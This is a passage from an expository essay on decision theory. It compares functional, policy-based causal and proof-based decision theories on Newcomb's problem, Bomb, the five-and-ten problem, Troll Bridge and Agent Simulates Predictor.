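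Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians have no trouble reasoning about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be true and its denial a contradiction. But mathematicians can do this partly because they don't know whether the conjecture is true. There is no such uncertainty once a program has calculated its output, and an agent that follows FDT is supposed to be almost certain that it one-boxes even while it considers the alternative.

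Another approach is to ask what would happen if the agent used a different function. The agent would go through a list of possible functions and imitate the best. But the predictor ran the agent's actual function, so imagining that the agent has a different one doesn't change the prediction. For this approach to recommend one-boxing, the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicted its actual function did so as if that function behaved like the imagined one, which brings back the original problem.

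Their last defence is that CDT has a similar problem. A deterministic agent can take only one act, yet CDT tells it to compare several. They argue that if such an agent cannot control what its function returns, it cannot control what its body does either. This reply works against someone who thinks determinism rules out choice, but it is weaker against Barnett, because an act that the past rules out is still logically possible and does not imply that the agent receives a billion dollars.

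### When two processes compute the same function

Even with an account of such suppositions, a follower of FDT has to know which things in the world run her function. The answer is clear when identical programs run on identical inputs. But the formula takes the agent's probabilities and diagram as inputs, so two people who follow FDT with slightly different beliefs are, strictly speaking, evaluating the function on different inputs. The formula doesn't determine how much the output for one should change when we suppose a different output for the other.

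The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gave an example in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. He is then worse off than a follower of CDT in his position, who also exists but stays childless.

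The recommendation depends on counting the father's deliberation as a run of the son's function. A defender of FDT can say that the case does not arise because no real father and son have the same beliefs and hopes. But no human predictor has an exact copy of the chooser's beliefs either, and Yudkowsky and Soares still favor one-boxing with such a predictor. So they must count near-copies in some cases and give a reason not to count the father.

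Schwarz's case also bears on their claim to know of no fair problem in which FDT does systematically worse than a rival. They concede that they cannot define a fair problem precisely. If someone keeps a copy of an agent who follows FDT and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does, that agent always loses, while followers of other theories may escape. They consider this unfair, but the punishment depends on how an agent acts, not on which theory the agent follows.

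The philosopher Will MacAskill argued in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is often no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the minus sign means "negative" in that country, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, but if it means "positive", the two calculators do the same thing in different notation. The physical process is the same under both readings, so on MacAskill's view, whether the calculators run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their displays.

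This example is less damaging to FDT than it looks. Under either reading, the foreign display depends on the sum of 6288 and 1048, and someone who has seen one display can work out the other. A defender of FDT could say that a prediction depends on the agent's function whenever a reliable rule connects the two, even if the algorithms aren't strictly the same. But a reliable rule may also connect a gene to smoking, and FDT is supposed to ignore that connection. If a reliable connection is enough, FDT gives the same advice as EDT about the gene. To avoid this, FDT's defenders would have to explain what else is required, which leaves MacAskill's question open.

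MacAskill presses the point with a series of cases. In the first, some physical process, like the lesion, influences both how people choose and whether the box is full. No one predicts anything, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. Next, someone who perhaps barely understands what they are doing looks at the same process and fills the box according to what it suggests about the chooser. In later cases the process becomes more elaborate, until it is a complete model of the chooser and FDT recommends one-boxing. The advice has to switch somewhere in the series, and he finds it implausible that a tiny change in the mechanism could make the difference when its accuracy stays the same.

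Neal's predictor in the town of Norwegians and Italians belongs near the beginning of the series, and he thinks FDT may recommend two-boxing against it. So FDT may recommend one-boxing only against predictors of a particular kind, although people often present it as the theory that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

A switch is not in itself a defect. EDT also switches, when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005. Suppose the predictor consults a perfect model of the chooser with probability m and otherwise goes by descent. Under FDT, one-boxing then gains

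m × 1,000,000 − 1,000 dollars,

so the advice switches when m is one in a thousand, but the value of each act changes smoothly. (This calculation is not in either critique.) Someone who is merely unsure whether a mechanism counts as running her function could treat m as her credence that it does. She should then take one box unless she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that it does not. This answers the complaint about a sudden jump, but only if there is something to be unsure about. If MacAskill is right that nothing settles whether the mechanism runs her function, m is not a credence in anything.

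### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known example has two open boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs 100 dollars. Taking Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the chooser to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict which box she would take. The predictor put the bomb in Left if the simulation showed her taking Right, and left it empty otherwise. Such predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion. The predictor left a note saying that the simulation showed her taking Right, so the bomb is in Left. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

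CDT and EDT both recommend paying the 100 dollars. FDT recommends taking Left. If her function returns Left when she sees the bomb, there is only one chance in a trillion trillion that the predictor puts a bomb there. If it returns Right, she almost certainly loses 100 dollars. Left therefore has the higher value unless she values her life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks this refutes FDT. He proposes that someone who knows for certain what each of her acts would bring about should choose the one with the better result, a principle that FDT violates.

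Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a milder case. A blackmailer has a program that will publish something ruinous, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. He runs it only against people he expects to pay. Suppose that when someone would refuse, he wrongly expects payment 0.09 per cent of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. Under FDT, the victim refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1 per cent, she would pay.

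A defender of FDT can say that if a trillion trillion people faced MacAskill's predictor with a policy of taking Left, all but about one would save 100 dollars. This is a reason to want the policy beforehand, but it is harder to see how it helps the one person who can see the bomb.

Another reply is that nobody could reasonably believe in such an accurate predictor. If the chooser values her life at 10 million dollars, FDT recommends Left only if she puts the chance of a mistake below 1 in 100,000. Finding a bomb in the box she was going to take gives her reason to suspect that the predictor is less accurate than she was told. However, FDT as stated ignores this observation and uses the probabilities she had before it. The reply therefore helps only if she doubted the predictor from the start, and MacAskill can stipulate that she did not.

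Applying Neal's simulation argument to MacAskill's case leads to a different analysis. Suppose the predictor showed the simulated chooser a bomb and the same note. A follower of CDT who sees a bomb may then be the simulation. If she is, taking Left harms nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real box empty, which saves the real chooser 100 dollars. Let L be the value of the real chooser's life in dollars, and ignore the predictor's rare errors.

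If she expects to take Right on seeing a bomb, she also expects the real chooser to see one, so she should think she is equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking Left would save 100 dollars if she is simulated and lose L − 100 if she is real. She should take Right whenever L is above 200, so a policy of taking Right is ratifiable. If she expects to take Left, she expects the real box to be empty. Seeing a bomb then makes her almost certain that she is simulated, so taking Left still looks best.

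CDT therefore permits both policies. Taking Left is optimal ex ante, since it costs nothing and the other policy costs 100 dollars. As with three simulations that vote, CDT doesn't determine which policy the chooser should expect of herself. But a follower of CDT who takes Left does so because she thinks the bomb is probably not real. If she is certain that it is real, she pays the 100 dollars, while a follower of FDT still takes Left. The two arguments for one-boxing disagree most clearly in this case, and the advice that follows from the simulation argument is more believable.

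What CDT and FDT recommend also depends on what the simulated chooser saw. If the predictor showed her two empty boxes, anyone who sees a bomb can be sure that she is real, so CDT recommends Right. FDT also recommends Right, provided her response to an empty box can differ from her response to a bomb, because the predictor never simulated her seeing a bomb and what she does when she sees one doesn't affect the prediction.

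### Barnett's policy-based causal theory

Barnett agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that predictors and simulations should matter to a chooser in a way that lesions should not, but wants a theory that mentions only physical causes. In *policy-based causal decision theory* (PCDT), the diagram contains a node for the agent's policy, meaning what kind of agent it is with respect to the problem at hand. The agent chooses the act a that maximises

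the sum over outcomes o of Cr(o | do(Policy = a)) × U(o),

where Cr is the agent's degree of belief, U is the value of the outcome, and "Policy = a" is short for being the kind of agent that does a in this problem. In Newcomb's problem the policy causes both the prediction and the act, so the theory recommends one-boxing. A follower of CDT could use the same diagram, but would intervene on the act, which has no arrow to the prediction.

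This avoids impossible suppositions, because the program considers what would have happened if it had been a different program, and that supposition is false but not contradictory. A defender of CDT will object that the program cannot now affect what kind of program the predictor examined. Barnett answers that a policy is just a list of acts for different problems, so an agent that can choose its act in this problem can choose that part of its policy. But it does not follow that choosing now changes what the policy was when the predictor examined it. The arrows in Barnett's diagram represent ordinary causal relations, but Barnett takes the unusual step of letting the agent start from a node in its past.

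That step makes the node's location important. Barnett places it at the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an artificial agent, this is its original source code, even if someone first sketched a rough version on a napkin. For a person, it is some collection of neurons. If the node did not have to implement the procedure, a determinist might have to put it at the beginning of the universe, and the agent would be choosing the universe's initial state.

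In Barnett's illustration, two programs play a prisoner's dilemma with Alice and Sue's payoffs, $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. In one scenario, a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build a program from it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy of both programs, so PCDT recommends cooperating. In another, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to write the same algorithm independently. Each program has its own policy node, with no arrow to the other program, so PCDT recommends defecting.

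FDT recommends cooperating in both scenarios. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently discover the same decision theory, and treat both as depending on the same function. Barnett's test is easier to apply, because we can find out who copied what from whom. But the programs in the two scenarios may be identical line for line, and it is odd for one pair to earn a million each and the other a thousand each because of what was on a whiteboard.

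The test also gives a clearer answer to MacAskill's series, which depends on whether the predictor's cue is an effect of the chooser's policy, however simple or complicated the mechanism. Descent is not an effect of anyone's policy, so PCDT recommends taking both boxes in the town of Norwegians and Italians. A record of how the chooser answered earlier questions may be an effect of their policy, and then even a crude predictor that uses it can justify one-boxing. The remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the policy. If a lesion affects how Susan decides, someone could count it as part of her policy, and PCDT would then recommend that she not smoke. Barnett would rather treat the lesion as an outside influence, but admits that the line looks "worryingly arbitrary".

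Because the policy node is the original code, when a predictor copied that code matters less under PCDT than under CDT. Suppose a researcher has copied an agent's code and can release a virus that costs each of them 150 dollars, which the agent can stop by paying 100. The researcher will release it only if confident of payment. The agent can now modify itself so that it will never pay. A follower of CDT treats the chance of an attack as a fixed p. It expects to lose 150 × p dollars if it makes the change and 100 × p if it does not, so it stays as it is. A follower of PCDT assumes the researcher can read its refusal in the original code, so it expects that there will probably be no attack.

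Barnett does not want agents to pretend that they prepared perfectly. Suppose a gym membership costs 600 dollars and is worth 550, but anyone who registered last year gets 100 dollars off. If you think there is a probability p that you registered, joining is worth

50 × p − 50 × (1 − p) = 100 × p − 50 dollars,

so you should join only if p is above one half. PCDT agrees, but only because Barnett treats policies as different when they differ about the present act, and does not let the agent choose whether it registered. A critic could call that convenient. Barnett replies that if you are really unsure whether you registered, registering was not under the control of the policy you are now choosing.

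A harder question is whether the agent should take its observations into account. Barnett considers the coin flip after which an updateless agent pays, now with a price of 5 dollars and a prize of 1,000,000. If the agent takes the result of the flip into account, paying loses 5 dollars. If it ignores the result, a policy of paying is worth 499,997.50 dollars. Barnett decides that the agent should ignore anything it learns between the policy node and the act, and so should pay. Barnett finds no compelling argument for this in the coin case itself, and defends it by pointing to Parfit's driver, who rescues only people who will pay once they are safe in town.

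Under the same rule, the chooser in Bomb should take Left. Her policy came first, then the prediction, then the sight of the bomb, and she has to choose as if she had not seen it. PCDT therefore still recommends the choice that MacAskill found absurd, even though Barnett replaces the abstract function with a physical cause. If Barnett let her use what she sees, she would pay the 100 dollars and live, but she would also refuse to pay the driver and would take both boxes whenever she could see the million.

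## A program that proves theorems about its own choice

FDT relies on a diagram that Yudkowsky and Soares assume someone has already drawn. If the chooser and its surroundings are both computer programs, the chooser may not need the diagram, because it can read the code and prove what follows from each act. Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), building on ideas from Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov.

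In Slepnev's model, the world is a program U that returns the agent's payoff. The agent is a program A, which has the source code of both programs. U calls A wherever something in the world depends on what A does. In Newcomb's problem this happens twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice:

```
U():
    prediction = A()
    opaque = 1,000,000 if prediction is "one box", otherwise 0
    choice = A()
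    return opaque if choice is "one box", otherwise opaque + 1,000
```

A works in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers:

```
A():
    search for proofs, up to a fixed length, of sentences of the form
        "if A() = a, then U() = u"
    return the act a that goes with the highest u found
```

To prove such a sentence, A supposes that it returns a certain act and works through U one line at a time.

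| Line of U | Supposing A() = "one box" | Supposing A() = "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| prediction | "one box" | "both boxes" |
| opaque | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| choice | "one box" | "both boxes" |
| return | 1,000,000 | 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 |

Each column is a short proof. The first shows that if A returns "one box", U returns 1,000,000, and the second shows that if A returns "both boxes", U returns 1,000. A therefore takes one box. The third line uses the shared computation, since the second call to A must give the same answer as the first. Neither proof uses anything about how A works.

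### Why the false supposition does no harm

The program A always returns the same act, so one of the two suppositions is false. In classical logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, which is how Barnett could derive a billion-dollar payoff from FDT's supposition. A needs some protection against such sentences.

An agent can choose badly even when it relies on true statements, as an example from a reader of Slepnev's post shows. Suppose act 1 pays 1,000 and act 2 pays 5, but an adviser tells the agent that act 1 pays 1 and act 2 pays 5. The agent takes act 2. Both of the adviser's statements are then true when read as "if" sentences. "If the agent takes act 1, it gets 1" is true because the agent did not take act 1. Slepnev replied that the difference between truth and provability seems to be "the heart of decision theory".

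A is protected because it considers every proof within its limit and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Suppose it found a proof that two-boxing pays 5. Two-boxing cannot pay both 5 and 1,000, so A could prove that it does not take both boxes. It could then prove that two-boxing pays a billion, which would make it take both boxes and contradict what it had just proved. This cannot happen if the axioms prove only true sentences. A therefore finds the two correct theorems and no others, as long as its limit leaves room for the few extra steps in this argument.

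### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that acts on the first suitable proof it finds has no such protection. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes one that must choose between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill. U returns the value of whichever bill A takes. A spends a long time looking for a proof that it gets x dollars if it takes the 5 and y dollars if it takes the 10, where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10.

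Let P be the sentence "if A takes the 5, U returns 5, and if A takes the 10, U returns 0". A proof of P would make P true, although it looks as if A should find no such proof and take the 10. If A found a proof of P, it would take the 5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because A would not have taken the 10.

This does not yet show that a proof of P exists. The missing step is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. In words, if the system can prove that P is true if P is provable, then it can prove P. With □X for "X is provable", this is

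□(□P → P) → □P.

The theorem implies that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because it seems the system should be able to prove the statement for every P.

Löb's theorem can also lead programs to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If FairBot can prove that its copy cooperates, it cooperates, and so does the copy. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

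In the five-and-ten problem, the same reasoning leads to a bad result:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. A searches for long enough to find a proof that favours the 5, so it takes the 5.
3. U returns 5, and A does not take the 10, so P is true.
4. A's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if P is provable, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.

A then finds a proof and takes the 5. A has made no logical mistake, and thinking for longer would not help. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious.

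Newcomb's problem allows a spurious proof of the same kind. Let P be "if A takes both boxes, U returns 1,000, and if A takes one box, U returns 0". Suppose A takes both boxes as soon as it can prove P. Proving P would then make P true, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. A therefore validly proves P, takes both boxes, and gets 1,000 dollars.

### How an agent might meet a bad proof

Demski and Garrabrant concede that they rigged their example by having A take the 10 only by default. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof of what it would get by taking each bill, then take the better bill. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the 10, because the correct proof is very short.

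Trying short proofs first is not a general solution, because a more complicated world makes the correct proof longer but not necessarily the spurious one. Slepnev (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, and illustrates it in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* by adding a long calculation to the part of U that pays 10. The correct proof has to work through this calculation while the spurious one can skip it, so an agent that tries short proofs first might take the 5. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might still take the 5 because of the spurious proof, and the choice would happen to be right.

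Slepnev also describes an agent that receives its proof from another program and checks it for errors before acting on it. The other program can still make the agent take the worse act by giving it a spurious proof, which passes the check because it is valid.

Benson-Tilsen (2014) argues in *UDT with Known Search Order* that the spurious argument works only if the agent knows it would find the proof that the 10 pays nothing before any proof that it pays something else. An agent that does not know the order of its own search cannot complete the argument.

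People do not seem to have this problem. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone who knows she will take the 10 might have absurd beliefs about what would happen if she took the 5, for example that she would have to be blind. Such a belief does no harm because the 5 is the worse option anyway. The program's absurd belief is about the better option, so the program avoids that option and never tests the belief.

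Making the agent slightly unsure of its own act does not reliably help. In another of their examples, an agent almost always takes the path on the left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would then be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left. Its probabilities for what happens if it goes right are well defined, but they describe a damaged agent instead of a healthy one.

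If the agent instead tries each act at random occasionally, and Newcomb's predictor can foresee only its usual choice, the agent will learn to take both boxes, like the learner Bell and colleagues studied. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant remarks that a truly random source, hidden from the rest of the world, would in effect let an agent follow CDT. Adding random choices therefore gives up the one-boxing that the proofs were meant to produce.

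### Taking the act that one has ruled out

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, uses a different repair, which Nesov had worked out earlier that year. Before A compares any payoffs, it follows an extra rule:

```
A():
    if the system proves "A() is not a" for some act a, return a
    for each act a, find a u such that the system proves
        "if A() = a, then U() = u"
    return the act a that goes with the highest u
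```

People call the first line "playing chicken with the universe". If the system proved that A does not take one box, A would take one box, and the system would have proved something false. The same is true of taking both boxes. So if the system proves only truths, it never proves that A avoids either act, and A never uses the first line.

This rule blocks the spurious proof in Newcomb's problem. A can already prove from U's code that one-boxing pays 1,000,000. If it could also prove that one-boxing pays 0, it could prove that it does not take one box, and the rule would make it take one box. In the five-and-ten problem, the argument fails at step 2. A proof of P would now make A take the 10, so P would be false. The system can no longer prove that P is true if P is provable, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

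The rule keeps A from proving in its own system what it will do. A proof that A takes one box would also prove that it does not take both, which would make A take both. Someone outside who trusts the axioms can still prove that A takes one box. Levi held that an agent cannot assign probabilities to the options it is deliberating about. Slepnev's agent can reason about its options only because its design keeps it from being certain which one it will take.

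### What the repair costs

No ordinary program can apply the rule to all possible proofs. If such a program finished and returned "one box", the record of its run could be turned into a proof that it does not return "both boxes", so the rule would have required it to take both. Slepnev therefore gives A a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program would ever stop. A can use it to check whether a proof exists without searching for one. The formal system cannot verify all of the oracle's answers, so it cannot reconstruct A's run and prove what A does.

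An ordinary program can get a similar effect by checking only proofs up to some length. A full record of the search is then longer than any proof it checked. But nothing in the world's code determines where to set the limit, and Slepnev regards it as an arbitrary constant. The search is also far too slow to be practical. If proofs use 50 different symbols, there are about 10 to the power of 170 strings of 100 symbols to check, and most interesting proofs are longer than 100 symbols. Slepnev said that anyone could write his 2010 agent in an ordinary programming language, but he agreed that it was completely impractical.

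Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) makes the repair through the order of the search. A shorter conference version appeared as *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015). Their algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to the outcome it is checking. In Newcomb's problem, it would first look for a proof that either choice pays 1,001,000 and find none. It would then find the proof that one-boxing pays 1,000,000 and return "one box". If arithmetic contained a proof that the agent never takes one box, it would also contain a proof that one-boxing pays 1,001,000. The algorithm would then return "one box" at the first stage, and the agent would again contradict the proof about its own choice.

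Benson-Tilsen proves that something like this is unavoidable for simple agents that use an oracle and know the order of their own search. Only searching first for the best possible outcome of every act guarantees the best available payoff. He still finds the strategy unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

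The protection works only when an agent evaluates its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where "High" pays 3, "Medium" pays 2 and "Low" pays 1. If their algorithm evaluates what this program should have done, it can prove that the program never outputs "Medium", and therefore that "Medium" would have paid 3. It may then recommend "Medium". This mistake has no effect on what the program outputs, so no contradiction rules the mistake out. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a program could have done, any more than it would for a rock with "Low" written on it.

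### What the proofs assume about the predictor

The model shows that a fully deterministic program can compare acts it will not take, without using a diagram or contradicting itself. It also shows that the program can derive one-boxing from the code alone, without assuming that it might be the simulation or that its choice affects the past.

But the proofs depend on how U is written. The version above predicts A by calling A, so the two answers obviously match. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post pointed out that the proofs fail if A cannot verify that the predictor's copy and the chooser are the same. A can still take one box when the predictor runs a different program, provided A can prove that both programs return the same answer. The proof search therefore has an advantage over FDT's diagram, in which someone must specify in advance which computations match.

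Some errors by the predictor are also harmless. Suppose it runs A perfectly and then reverses the answer at random one time in a hundred. If U returns the expected payoff, A can prove the same values that FDT gives, and it takes one box. But A cannot prove the payoffs if the predictor relies on a rough model of A and is right 99 per cent of the time for reasons nobody can prove. The same is true if the predictor bases its prediction on A's descent. Slepnev's 2011 agent gives up when it cannot prove a payoff for every act.

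A defender of CDT has a more basic complaint about the code. By the time A chooses, the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so U could replace the first call to A with its result. If that result is "one box", U starts with 1,000,000 in the opaque box whatever A does. A can then prove that one-boxing pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing pays 1,001,000, so it takes both boxes. One-boxing therefore depends on a description of the problem that includes the source of the prediction but not its result. That description fairly represents what the chooser knows in the standard problem. But a defender of CDT can accept both the description and the theorems and still deny that the theorems answer the right question, because they establish only which payoff goes with each act.

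### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* (Demski 2019) presents a problem in which such theorems lead to strange advice. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, and the agent then gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows it up if and only if the agent crosses and the axioms of Peano arithmetic are inconsistent. Hardly any mathematician thinks they are, so the bridge should be safe.

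The agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove, and wades if it can prove nothing useful. Its reasoning follows an argument by Sam Eisenstat. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays −10 but crosses anyway. It must then also have proved that crossing pays something better. Together, the two proofs imply that it does not cross. Since it does cross, its axioms are inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing pays −10. The agent has shown that if it can prove that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that crossing pays −10, so it wades through the stream.

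Demski is troubled by the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. The agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to the wading itself, since the agent cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

The agent's refusal to cross is harder to excuse in a version with probabilities. The adapted repair rule is that the agent takes any act to which it gives zero probability. Otherwise it maximises expected value. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the repair rule. By a similar argument, the agent becomes certain that crossing ends badly, however small the harm. If the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile unless the agent was more than 99.99999 per cent sure of an explosion, yet it still refuses. Demski adds that one kind of learning agent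 might cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop.

One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so that its axioms are consistent. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, only an inconsistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the agent should not cross. Demski grants that the reasoning is not obviously pathological, but compares it to a chess player rejecting a move because only a madman would make it, and a madman would play the rest of the game badly. He argues that the player has to work out what the move leads to before she can call it mad.

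Demski also compares the problem to the smoking lesion, because crossing is a sign of a hidden fault in the agent and the fault causes the bad outcome. On this view, proof-based agents resemble followers of EDT, since both add "I do this" to what they know and see what follows. That would weaken the proofs' support for one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, the agent leaves the 1,000 dollars because of a theorem linking its act to a payoff, and a theorem of the same form makes it refuse a safe crossing at the bridge.

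A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post proposed separating the two cases by counting only theorems that A can prove without reading its own code. This test allows the proofs in Newcomb's problem, which use only the text of U, and excludes the proof at the bridge, which depends on the agent's reasons for crossing. But if the predictor runs a separate copy of A's code instead of calling A, then A has to read its own code to recognise the copy. The test would then also exclude the proof that one-boxing pays a million.

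## A chooser that can compute the prediction

Suppose the chooser is a program with far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can read the chooser's code and reason about it in general terms, but does not have time to run it. The chooser has the predictor's code and enough time to run it. Gary Drescher posed this problem, and Vladimir Slepnev wrote it up in 2011 as "Agent simulates predictor".

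One would expect extra computing power to help the chooser, or at least to do no harm. Instead it costs the chooser 999,000 dollars:

1. The chooser runs the predictor's program and reads the forecast.
2. It adds the forecast to what it knows about the problem. The opaque box now holds a known sum X, which is either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing.
3. It compares the two acts. One-boxing pays X and two-boxing pays X + 1,000, so it takes both boxes.
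4. The predictor cannot run steps 1 to 3, but it can tell from the code that the chooser will go through them, and that step 3 ends the same way for either value of X. It therefore forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
5. The chooser leaves with 1,000 dollars.

A chooser with a slower processor cannot finish step 1 in time. It has to treat the prediction as depending on what its own code returns, as Slepnev's proof-searching agent does, so it takes one box. If the predictor can work this out, the slower chooser gets the million.

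A follower of CDT who is sure she is not a simulation loses nothing by being able to compute the prediction, because she would have taken both boxes anyway. But the ability is a problem for agents designed to get the million. An updateless agent picks its policy without using its observations, but this does not solve the problem, because the prediction is a mathematical fact about what a program returns rather than an observation. Ordinary probability theory gives such facts a probability of 1 from the start. To get the million, the agent would also have to be updateless about its own calculations.

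### More time or stronger axioms

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by a writer called orthonormal, turns this into a theorem. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs, and either can be stronger than the other by searching for longer or by using stronger axioms. The weaker axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, and the stronger are those of ZFC, the standard set theory, which can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

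In the first case, the predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic without limit, and the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to some length. The agent cannot run the predictor's whole search, but it can reason about it. The agent's own run is finite, so Peano arithmetic can prove how it ends, and ZFC can prove that such a proof is correct. The agent therefore proves that the predictor will predict one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes, so it takes one box and gets the million.

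In the second case, the agent and the predictor swap roles. The agent can now trace the predictor's finite search, so for either forecast it can prove that two-boxing pays whatever that forecast puts in the opaque box, plus 1,000 dollars. The predictor cannot run the agent's unlimited search, but it can prove that the agent will take both boxes under either forecast, because ZFC rules out that the agent will find a false proof that one-boxing pays more. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty.

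One comment on the post points out that in both the second case and Slepnev's 2011 model, the agent cannot prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The agent may therefore be right to take both boxes, since it has no grounds for trusting the prediction, but this defence works only for agents that rely on proofs. An agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims can learn from experience that a stronger system is reliable, yet it may still run the predictor, treat the result as fixed and take both boxes.

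### Whether the problem is fair

A fair predictor responds to what the agent does, regardless of how the agent decides. Chris Leong asks in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* whether the predictor in this problem is fair. It can follow only algorithms below a certain complexity and may be wrong about the rest, so the agent's choice of algorithm seems to matter apart from the action it produces.

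In the five steps above, however, the predictor makes no mistake. The fast chooser gets 1,000 dollars because it takes both boxes. A program that ran the predictor and then took one box whatever it found would get the million, if the predictor could work this out from its code. The objection applies to code too tangled for the predictor to follow. Two programs that both take one box might get different sums because one is easier to read. So the problem is fair to choosers whose behaviour the predictor can work out, including Slepnev's fast chooser.

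One reply to Leong imagines a long series of such problems in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. If the agent keeps taking one box, the predictor will come to expect it, however complicated the code is, so only the policy matters. This makes the problem fair, but may also make it easier. If the agent cares about later rounds, CDT could recommend leaving the thousand now, because doing so leads the predictor to expect one-boxing later. The original difficulty remains only if the agent doesn't care about later rounds.

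Another reply concedes that the problem is not fair "in spirit", because it fits none of three formal classes of fair problem that the commenter had defined. But those classes don't cover ordinary programs with limited running time, and any agent that anyone builds will be such a program. The problem's failure to fit is therefore a better reason to look for a wider class than to dismiss the problem.

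The problem is consistent, since we could write both programs and run them, and the predictor would correctly forecast two-boxing. It may seem contradictory because we assume that the forecast is right when we work out what the predictor does, but that it stays the same whatever the agent does when we work out what the agent does. The second assumption is part of the agent's reasoning about an act it does not take, and people who favour one-boxing think that reasoning is the mistake.

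Soares and Fallenstein describe a game that suggests why the problem matters outside Newcomb's. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a superb predictor, so he writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does so, because 1 dollar is the most it can get given the human's 9. The agent therefore gets 8 dollars less than the human, despite being the better predictor. A commenter on Leong's post, who believes they invented the game, thinks that Drescher meant his problem to capture this feature of bargaining, much as Newcomb's problem captures something about the prisoner's dilemma.

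### Choosing a policy before using the forecast

The fast chooser loses the million because it uses the forecast in deciding, not because it knows the forecast. It could instead pick a policy for responding to each possible forecast before looking at the actual one. The problem then resembles the version with transparent boxes, where a chooser with the right policy sees the million and still leaves the thousand.

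*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) gives a precise version of this remedy. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it runs. The algorithm works like a market in which simple programs trade bets on claims and the prices serve as probabilities. Let P(n) be the state of the market after n stages. An agent that has time to run n stages would normally run all of them and then take the act that looks best. Demski's agent pauses at a much earlier stage, f(n), and uses the probabilities it has there to choose a policy, which is a program that takes P(n) as input and returns an act. It then runs the remaining stages and does what the policy prescribes.

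Suppose the agent can run a million stages and f is the natural logarithm, one of Demski's suggestions. The agent then picks its policy at about stage 14. Suppose also that the predictor can run 1,000 stages. (The last figure is only for illustration.)

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 | The agent fixes its policy |
| 1,000 | The predictor makes its forecast |
| 1,000,000 | The agent knows the forecast and applies its policy |

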